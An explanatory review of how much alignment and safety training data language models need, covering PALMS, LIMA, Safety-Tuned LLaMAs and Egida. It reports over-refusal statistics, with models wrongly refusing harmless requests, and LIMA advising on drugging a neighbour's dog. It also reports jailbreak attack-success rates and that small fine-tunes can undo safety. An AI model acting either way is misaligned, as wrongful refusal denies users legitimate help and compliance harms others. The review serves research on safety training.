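# How much data is needed to teach value and safety norms to language models

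## Alignment data and how its quantity is measured

Developers use alignment data to teach a language model values, norms or safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a burglary or answering a question about inheritance in a way that a particular community would accept. An alignment dataset contains example answers, judgements about which answer is better, or both. Published datasets differ greatly in size. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared a set of 2,400 examples with one of 262,000. Experiments can show whether a developer needs the larger set, but only if researchers are careful about what they count and which answers score well on the test.

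### From base model to assistant

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and many skills, but it hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, so it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions. To improve the model's knowledge of a particular language or field, developers sometimes add continued pretraining, which uses the same method on a narrower body of plain text.

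*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how training was divided for a model family whose data and training stages are all public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger version, building the base model took about 47 days, and turning it into an assistant, which is when most alignment data is used, took about nine.

The usual first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Each SFT item pairs a prompt with one good answer. For example, the prompt might be "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What poison leaves no trace?" and the answer "I won't help you poison the dog. Keep a log of the noise and take it to the council." Training raises the probability of that answer, token by token, given that prompt.

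A preference pair adds a second answer and marks which of the two is better. For the question about the dog, the refusal would be marked as better and a reply naming a poison and a dose as worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the starting model to limit how far the new model drifts. Developers can build the pairs from the model's own answers. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, the researchers sampled three answers to each harmful prompt and formed a pair when the three included both a refusal and an unsafe answer.

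Reinforcement learning does not require example answers. The model writes its own, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network trained on preference pairs.

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, point out that pretraining has already shaped how a model behaves before alignment begins. A dataset large enough for one base model may therefore be too small for another. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe such a failure in a small Brazilian Portuguese model. After DPO, the model scored almost perfectly on its training pairs but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. They attribute this to a strong tendency to comply, which a small dataset could not change.

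### What to count

The commonest unit is the example, meaning one SFT item. It is also the crudest. Take two sets of 1,000 examples, where prompt and answer together average 60 tokens in one set and 600 in the other:

1,000 × 60 = 60,000 tokens

1,000 × 600 = 600,000 tokens

Two datasets can have the same number of examples while one contains ten times as much text to learn from. Real datasets differ as widely. Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026), in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, list two sources of about 15,000 examples each, one with 4.4 million tokens and the other, made up of dialogues, with 22.5 million. They also used 91,000 short translation pairs totalling only 5 million tokens. The dialogues average about 1,500 tokens each and the translation pairs about 55.

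Token counts can also mislead. Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English on the three model families that Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tested in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, so the same token budget covers less than half as many words of Greek. Datasets with equal token counts may also give different results. In *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025) held the total at about 11,550 tokens and varied the number and length of examples. On a bias-detection task, mean accuracy was 29.4% with 455 short examples and 27.8% with 171 long ones. This is only weak evidence that the split matters, because the gap is small and the models had at most a billion parameters.

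Preference pairs should be counted separately from SFT examples, because a pair contains two answers and a judgment of which is better, while an SFT example has only one answer. Many pairs can also share a prompt. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, made 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts by sampling 600 answers to each prompt and matching them into 300 pairs. SFT examples can share prompts too, as when Menezes and colleagues turned 465 harmful prompts into 1,539 refusal examples. For teaching norms, the number of unique prompts is probably the better measure, since it limits how many different situations the model is trained on.

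Alignment data can also be measured as a share of the whole training mix, and changing that share can change the result even when the alignment data stays the same. Menezes and colleagues kept their 1,539 refusals and 145 examples of helping with harmless requests, but raised the number of ordinary examples from 200 to 1,700. Refusals therefore fell from 82% to 45% of the training examples. The model trained on the first mix wrongly refused half of the harmless test requests, while the model trained on the second wrongly refused 23.5%. These tests were tiny, with 34 harmless requests and 16 harmful ones. A more careful comparison, with a separate training run for each mix, also found that wrongful refusals fell, from 32.4% to 5.9%, as ordinary data rose from 10% to 50% of the mix.

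In *DataRx* (2026), which covers three models, better safety generally came with more wrongful refusals. Adding a small amount of one safety dataset sharply cut the rate of successful attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The suggested reason is that the selected examples covered too narrow a range of risks.

### Unsafe rate, over-refusal and unfamiliar situations

Researchers usually score safety training with two measures. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model refuses. *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of these harmless requests, gives two examples: a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

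A low unsafe rate alone is weak evidence that a small dataset has taught a model judgement, because a few hundred curt refusals might have taught it simply to refuse. A model that answered every prompt with "I can't help with that" would have an unsafe rate of zero, but its over-refusal rate would be 100% and it would be useless in practice.

One remedy is to combine the two scores. With U for the average unsafe rate and O for average over-refusal, Li and colleagues use the F1 score, a harmonic mean:

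F1 = 2(1 − U)(1 − O) / [(1 − U) + (1 − O)]

A model that always refuses scores 0. But the formula contains a value judgement. A model with 5% unsafe answers and 40% over-refusal scores 0.74, while one with 15% of each scores 0.85, even though it gives unsafe answers three times as often. Whether the second model is better depends on how harmful those answers are.

Refusals are also a poor measure of safety. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests a base model on XSTest, a standard set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and labels refusal and harm separately. An automatic grader marked 62% of the non-refusal answers to unsafe prompts as harmful. The other 38% were neither refusals nor marked harmful, so a study that counts refusals will get a different number from one that counts harmful answers.

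Both scores depend on which prompts go into the test. An out-of-distribution test uses situations that differ from the training data in kind, not only in wording. If the training examples are one-line requests for dangerous recipes, a hundred new one-line requests make an ordinary test. An out-of-distribution test might place the request inside a film script, or give the model an email account and check whether it forwards a stranger's medical file. A model can do well on the ordinary test by learning what the examples look like, so only the out-of-distribution test gives much evidence that it has learned the norm.

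### What the next thousand examples buy

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training data. Two shapes come up repeatedly. The first is an exponential plateau:

P(n) = Pmax − (Pmax − P0) exp(−n/k)

Here n is the number of examples, P0 the performance before training, Pmax the ceiling, and k a constant that sets how fast the model approaches it. The second shape is a power law, in which error shrinks in proportion to a power of n:

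error(n) = c · n^(−a)

An example with invented numbers shows how the plateau and the power law differ. Performance is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model handles safely. The plateau uses P0 = 40, Pmax = 95 and k = 500. The power law uses a = 0.3, with c chosen so that the error at 1,000 examples is 12%.

| Examples | Plateau | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| 2,000 | 94.0% | 90.3% |
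| 10,000 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| 100,000 | 95.0% | 97.0% |

On the plateau curve, the second thousand examples add 6.4 points, the third thousand add less than one, and further examples add nothing. On the power law, each additional thousand always helps, but less than the one before: the second adds about 2.2 points and the eleventh less than 0.2. With this exponent, halving the error always takes ten times the data. If the plateau curve is right, a developer with 2,000 examples has little reason to collect more. If the power law is right, increasing to 100,000 would cut the remaining failures by more than two thirds, which might well be worth the money if the failures are serious.

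There is evidence for both a plateau and a power law. Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024), in *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, fitted a plateau to results from three alignment datasets of roughly 28,000 to 122,000 examples. They took measurements during a single pass through each dataset rather than training a new model for each size, so some of the flattening may come from the training schedule. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained separate models on up to about 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding and similar tasks, and found that accuracy followed a power law. In mathematics and multi-step questions, improvement in format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling.

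The amount of data needed to teach values and norms may depend on whether learning them is more like learning a style or learning to reason. If refusing to help a burglar mostly means adopting a style of reply, a few hundred examples could be enough. Weighing one duty against another looks more like reasoning, so it seems safer to expect gradual improvement as more data is added.

Loss can also follow a power law with a floor, as in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), where a constant stands for the loss that no amount of data removes. For preference data, Aouad and colleagues derived and then measured a gain that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that term from about 2.5 to 3.6. They used a large reward model instead of people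 to judge responses, and their prompts were general, so the result may not carry over to safety.

### When small really matches large

To test whether 2,000 alignment examples work as well as 200,000, researchers have to train the same base model on each dataset with the same settings. Otherwise, the smaller dataset may appear sufficient only because it was used with a better base model.

Next, the team runs a size-matched comparison by training a third model on 2,000 examples drawn at random from the rival's set. If this model does as well as the team's own, the large set was larger than necessary and the team's careful selection added nothing. If it does worse, the content of the small set made the difference. Li and colleagues ran this check, using random subsets of 2,400 examples from each larger dataset alongside the full versions. The check is demanding, since *Rethinking Data Selection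 at Scale* (2024) found that nearly every selection method it tested struggled to beat random choice on pools of millions of examples.

The answers in the sets being compared should also come from the same source. If a stronger model or a better writer produced the answers in the small set, the comparison measures the writer's skill rather than the effect of quantity. The form and length of the answers also matter. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on explanations of why a request is harmful wrongly refused requests less often than models trained on bare refusals, at every size from 256 to 2,048 examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024), selecting long answers beat random selection in every comparison. A clean control keeps the prompts and changes only the answers, as one baseline in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025)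 does.

Finally, a test that compares a small dataset with a large one must differ from both, or the result may only reflect which dataset is more similar to the test. An out-of-distribution test also gives the large dataset its best chance to show an advantage, since rare situations are what a small dataset is most likely to lack.

All of this assumes the measured differences are real. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some starting values. Scores on their Greek reasoning test ranged over 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or method they had measured. That range is also far larger than the gap between the two invented curves above at any size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs for each configuration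 compared, which they did not have the resources for.

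## Eighty and one thousand examples in PALMS and LIMA

The case for small alignment datasets goes back to two experiments. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021), from OpenAI, used 80 examples to move the GPT-3 family of language models towards a written set of values. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, trained a general assistant on 1,000 examples and offered an explanation of why so few were enough. The models are now very old, but researchers still argue about the explanation.

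### Eighty answers about values

Solaiman and Dennison picked eight sensitive categories, such as health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote a position on each. Their position on human characteristics, for instance, was that the model should treat beauty and likeability as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. They based the positions on US and international human rights law and did not intend them to be universal.

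Next they wrote 80 questions. Only ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted categories where GPT-3 had done badly. The other 70 covered history, science, technology and government policy, and included one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. A professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. For the ten sensitive questions the writer worked from an outline of the position, and for the rest the researchers checked the answers and edited them where needed. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers, and the results were worse and more biased.

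The whole dataset came to about 120 KB of text. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) compares this with the 570 GB used to train GPT-3, which makes it about one part in 4.75 million. (The percentage printed there, 0.000000211%, is a hundred times too small.)

PALMS used 80 examples, a number based on trial runs with the largest model. Changes in punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60 examples, so the researchers began with 70 and added ten after a round of testing. The trials mostly measured form, so they don't show how many examples it takes to teach a value.

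PALMS fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, matched for length, to check whether good prose alone would help. Each model answered five new questions in each category three times, for a total of 120 answers. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for agreement with the written position, without knowing which model it came from. An automatic scorer measured toxicity.

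The values-trained models had the lowest toxicity, the base models the highest, and the controls fell in between. Human ratings also favoured the values-trained models, and the benefit grew with model size. These are the average ratings for the 175-billion-parameter model:

| Category | Base model | After 80 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
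| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The average rating rose from 2.88 to 3.92, but the gains were uneven. Solaiman and Dennison print five of their ten sensitive questions. These five are about beauty, likeability, a boss who yells, a cheating spouse and a violent spouse. None is about sex or terrorism, where ratings changed least. Perhaps the model mainly learned the topics it saw, but the rating for politics rose by 1.20, and none of the five questions is about politics either.

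An answer rated near 4 can also contain bad advice. When a child described abuse by a teacher, the values-trained model recognised grooming and suggested telling the police or a friend's parent, but also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice. PALMS includes this answer because its rating was close to the category's average.

The control passages were ordinary prose, while the values dataset and the test both used questions and answers. Some of the advantage that models trained on the values dataset had over the control may therefore come from learning to answer questions. A better control would have used neutral questions with equally well-written answers.

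The results were less impressive outside the question format. PALMS also gave the models sentence openings about religious groups and recorded the most common descriptive word. For Muslims, the smallest model's top word was "Brotherhood" before training on the 80 examples and "Terrorism" afterwards. The largest model's top word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which is less hostile than "Terrorism" but was not the aim of the training.

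Solaiman and Dennison suggested that as models grow exponentially, developers should need linearly fewer examples to produce the same change. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every size of model received the same 80 examples. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training set, so they speculated that the model was drawing on pretraining text that already expressed the desired attitude. If so, they warned, the method might work less well for cultures that the pretraining data underrepresents.

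### One thousand answers for a general assistant

LIMA was a test of general helpfulness, with values as a small part. Zhou and colleagues took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied questions with answers in one consistent style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only highly rated answers and dropped those that were very short, very long or in the first person. They used the examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, for SFT on the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, without preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

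Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples. This comparison is the most useful here because it holds the base model fixed, but the two datasets differed in quality as well as size, since another language model had generated Alpaca's answers.

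To separate these factors, the team ran smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6:

- **More data.** Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold brought no improvement.
- **Better data.** With 2,000 examples in each set, filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than unfiltered ones.
- **More varied data.** 2,000 Stack Exchange examples beat 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The researchers acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways.

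The reliability of the first result depends on the grader. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the same answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it rated the LIMA copy's answer better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's answer better 0.24% of the time. On multi-step factual questions, however, it rated the more accurate model higher. Still, a flat curve from a grader like this may only mean that the style of the answers has stopped improving.

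Careful selection may also matter less than LIMA suggested. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained a range of base models on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. LIMA's examples gave no substantial advantage over random samples of the same size from Alpaca or UltraChat, another general dataset. *RAISE* (2025) reports that on Tulu 3, a high-quality collection, no method of selecting 1% of the data beat training on all of it, while the best 5% selections did marginally better than the whole. So a small subset can work well, but it may need to be 5% of a large collection.

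### LIMA's thirteen safety examples

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. Their answers refused all or part of the request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of the 30 sensitive prompts in the test set, including six of the ten with malicious intent.

LIMA refused some openly harmful requests outright, such as one for a celebrity's address. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit. In one prompt, a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and wanted to slip something into its food that would "look natural". LIMA recommended a drug and explained which form was easiest to measure.

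With only ten prompts, six safe answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true rate of safe answers. There was also no matching run without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much they helped.

Later results suggest that LIMA's data as a whole may make a model less safe. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) scored answers to harmful requests on a scale where higher is worse and Meta's own chat model got 1.00. LIMA tuning raised the score of Llama 2 7B from 3.84 to 4.63 and that of the 13B version from 4.34 to 4.61, probably because the other 987 examples teach the model to do what it is asked. Urial, a prompt that shows the base model a few sample answers and involves no training, lowered the 7B model's score to 1.29.

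### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

In other words, a base model was trained on encyclopedias, forum arguments and patient answers to questions, and it can continue text in any of these styles. Alignment training teaches it which style to use. If that is all it has to learn, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

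LIMA's best demonstration was a test of conversation. The training data contained no dialogues, and the model failed 15 of 42 turns in ten live chats. With 30 dialogues added to the training set, it failed one turn in 46. Thirty examples can hardly have taught the model what a conversation is, so it must have had most of the skill already.

The terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" are vague. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to imply that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance. Because reasoning kept improving with more data in their experiments, they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". A defender could reply that the model already had the reasoning ability and that further examples only made it easier to use. Two later studies tried to make the disagreement more precise.

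### Changing only the last layer

Chen and colleagues defined superficial knowledge by where in the model it can be stored. A language model turns a prompt x into an internal state f(x), and a final layer of weights W turns that state into a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze everything except the final layer and trained an adjustment to it, ΔW:

scores = (W + ΔW) · f(x)

They trained ΔW to imitate the token probabilities of Llama 2's chat version. Since f(x) stays the same, the base model can't learn to process the prompt differently. It can only change which words it picks. For the 7B model the results were:

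| Test | Base model | New final layer only | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The final layer was enough for the safety and toxicity tests but fell well short in mathematics. On truthfulness, it nearly matched the chat version in the 7B model, but in the 13B model it reached only 55% against the chat version's 71%. Much of the difference between base and chat models was in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, which fits the idea that alignment largely changes how an answer begins.

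This is good evidence that refusing a plainly harmful request is a shallow skill. It is weaker evidence that a few examples can teach it, because ΔW learned from a chat model that had already had full alignment training. The harmful requests were also mostly direct, unlike the disguised ones LIMA failed on. Shallow safety may also be easy to lose. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised it.

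A change in behaviour also doesn't always come from the last layer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers could recover the right answer from the models' internal states, but the models' own answers were poor and often backwards. In two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, SFT had changed the answers, and the change came from the early layers.

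Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. A small dataset can thus change how a model uses what it already represents, yet make its answers worse on an unfamiliar kind of text.

### Measuring alignment as program length

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced "knowledge" with something countable. They defined the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on it:

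C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would have to be very long, since it must understand English as well as do arithmetic. Now let the program call a language model with weights θ, without counting the weights towards its length:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, the first quantity is large and the second is small. "Small" has no official cut-off, so the researchers plot length against performance.

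Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they searched for short programs. Some programs stored compressed training examples, others a small set of additional weights or a prompt. Any program that works gives an upper limit on the complexity. Before adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. These are some of the lengths they found:

| Base model and task | Program length | Performance |
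|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% correct |
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 1.2 million bits (151 KB) | 78.4% correct |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | translation score of 34.4, up from 22.6 |
| All three models, instruction following | just over 10 million bits (1.25 MB) | each model's maximum |

The first program is so short that it probably contains little mathematics. The results also help settle the argument with Raghavendra and colleagues, since they show that a short program can be enough for good performance while the last few points take a much longer one. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 GB. After full post-training, a short program was enough for those last points too, and going beyond about 1.25 KB made little difference. This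 may be partly because the post-training data included the training sets for the mathematics and instruction-following tests.

Program length is an imperfect guide to how much data a developer needs, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program and not the work of finding it. A tiny set of additional weights may come from training on a very large dataset. Only the programs that store their own training examples put a direct limit on the data needed. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the study did not measure how long a program for acting on a value would be.

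### Norms a model has read about and norms it has not

The hypothesis predicts that a few examples are enough when a norm appears throughout the pretraining text, as the norm against poisoning other people's pets does. The model has already learned the norm and only needs to be trained to act on it. PALMS fits this prediction, and so does a result from Harada and colleagues, who found that the datasets that helped most tended to be those whose text the base model could already predict well.

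Pretraining data may also make a model easier or harder to align. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI were better aligned after SFT and DPO than models that had SFT and DPO without that extra text. Text about misaligned AI could have the opposite effect.

But a model can have learned a norm and still fail to recognise that it applies. LIMA's training data surely included the norm that people shouldn't drug their neighbours' dogs. For cases like this, the number of examples needed probably depends on how many ways a harmful request can be disguised, which the hypothesis doesn't estimate.

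The pretraining text may lack a norm entirely, such as a small community's unwritten rule about who inherits a house. The model then has no existing manner of writing that contains the rule, so the examples have to teach the rule itself, with its exceptions. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect that 80 or 1,000 examples will be enough for this.

The nearest evidence concerns facts, and it is discouraging. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether a base model ever answered them correctly over many attempts, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. Performance peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, but it had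 become less accurate on other questions. When every training fact was unknown, that accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8%. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that training on new individuals quickly made a model worse at recalling the ones it had learned before, and that mixing in old facts only partly helped.

Fine-tuning can teach some new knowledge, though. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining. They then asked two-step questions, which require recalling an event and combining it with other knowledge. The base model's accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. A version first trained on multi-step reasoning reached 55%, or 71% when the researchers put the event in the prompt instead of training on it.

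A norm isn't quite a fact, so the CARE experiments on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture are a closer test. The gains in those experiments depended on the base model. A developer could use Gekhman and colleagues' method and ask the base model about a norm in several ways. If the model never gives the right rule, the developer should probably put the rule in the prompt or expect to need many more examples than PALMS did.

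## A few hundred safety examples in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

It is unclear how much LIMA's 13 safety examples helped. To isolate the effect of safety examples, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) kept the general training data fixed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* and changed only the number of safety examples. They measured both harmful answers and wrongful refusals.

Meta had published a similar curve two months earlier in *Llama 2* (2023). As Meta raised the share of safety data, safety scores improved sharply, helpfulness stayed level and false refusals became more common. But Meta didn't release the data, so Bianchi and colleagues' curve was probably the first outsiders could reproduce.

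### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

The general data was a random sample of 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. For the safety data, Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. They used GPT-3.5 to turn each question into an instruction, so "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. GPT-3.5 also wrote a safe answer to each one, usually a refusal, and the researchers checked the answers by hand.

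They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples to the general data and used each mix for SFT on the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. A model trained on human ratings scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 4.

With no safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harm started to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Bianchi and colleagues summarise this as 3% of the training data, or a few hundred examples. General ability hardly changed, with no LLaMA 7B score moving by more than 0.6 points on three standard question-answering tests.

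*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* shows most of the curve only in charts, but *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports the numbers from a close replication. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues drew safety examples at random from the same collection, added them to 20,000 Alpaca examples, trained Llama 2 7B and used the same harm score. They also measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests strengthened with attack techniques.

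| Safety examples | Share of training data | Mean harm score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 350 | 1.7% | 0.75 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% |

Take the row for 500 examples:

Share of training data: 500 / 20,500 = 2.4%

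Fall in harm score with 500 examples: 2.37 − 0.64 = 1.73

Fall in harm score with 1,000 examples: 2.37 − 0.57 = 1.80

Fraction achieved by the first 500: 1.73 / 1.80 = 96%

The second 500 examples therefore add only 4% of the improvement, which is close to the margin of error. They may still be worth having, since the rate of successful attacks fell by almost a fifth, from 8.7% to 7.1%, though that difference is also uncertain.

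The harm score falls more slowly at first than it would under either of the standard curve shapes. The first 50 examples lower it by 0.21, while going from 100 to 150 lowers it by 0.36, the steepest drop on the curve. A team that gave up after trying 50 examples would miss that drop.

One experiment by Bianchi and colleagues suggests that so few examples were enough because the models already had much of what they needed. Even the models trained without safety data usually gave a safe answer when asked whether they agreed with a hateful claim, but they wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

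The safety behavior the models learned was also rather narrow. Models trained on the original questions obeyed malicious instructions more often than those trained on the rewritten instructions. The tests contained only direct requests, with no deliberate attempts to get around the training.

Bianchi and colleagues didn't find out whether larger models need more safety examples. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to become equally safe. This somewhat supports the guess in PALMS that larger models need fewer examples.

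### The cost in wrongful refusals

When trained with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The wording of the answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* reuses 256 of the same safety examples, mixed with 1,024 from Alpaca, on newer base models. The researchers kept the requests and rewrote the answers in several ways. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with two test sets of each kind:

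| Training answers contain | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| A stock refusal, then a reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| A stock refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| A reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| A reason that names the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

A reason that names the act begins, for example, "Counterfeiting money is illegal", while a vaguer one would refer to "this kind of behavior". Dropping the stock refusal produced most of the improvement, raising the share of harmless requests that the model answered from about 40% to between 60% and 71%. Naming the act raised the share further, to between 72% and 80%, compared with 60% to 66% for the vaguer reasons. Together the two changes nearly doubled the share, but the model also gave a few more harmful answers. This is probably because a stock apology is the same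 for every request, so the model learns to associate it with alarming words, while a specific reason links the answer to what the user wants to do.

In the newer experiment, 256 safety examples with stock refusals caused at least as much over-refusal as 2,000 did in the older one. The experiments used different models and graders, but safety examples also made up 20% of the newer mix and only 9% of the older one. A developer who follows the advice to use "a few hundred" safety examples should also include the 20,000 general examples.

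### Two thousand preference pairs in Egida

The nearest equivalent for preference pairs is Egida, a dataset from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center described in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 2,949 dangerous requests and put them into about 20 styles of jailbreak, or prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The training and test sets shared no topics or jailbreak styles, which makes this a harder test than the direct requests in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*.

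The researchers gave the training prompts to four models that had already had full safety training, two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. When a model gave an unsafe answer, they paired it with a safe answer from a different model. They then used DPO to train each model on the pairs made from its own unsafe answers, between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model.

Attack success fell by 10% to 30%, apparently in percentage points. This drop came from training on 2,000 pairs according to the abstract, but from training on the whole set according to the results section. Both descriptions are roughly right for three of the models, which made most of their gains with the first 2,000 pairs. The smallest Qwen model improved more or less steadily as the data grew.

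Model family mattered more than size. After training on 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no explanation in the developers' technical reports.

The families also differed in over-refusal. The larger Llama model refused more than 20% of harmless test prompts after almost 4,000 pairs. With extra data from other sources, the smaller Llama model reached 35% at 50,000 pairs, and 70% on a harder set of prompts. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even at 100,000 pairs, so no single dataset size would suit both families.

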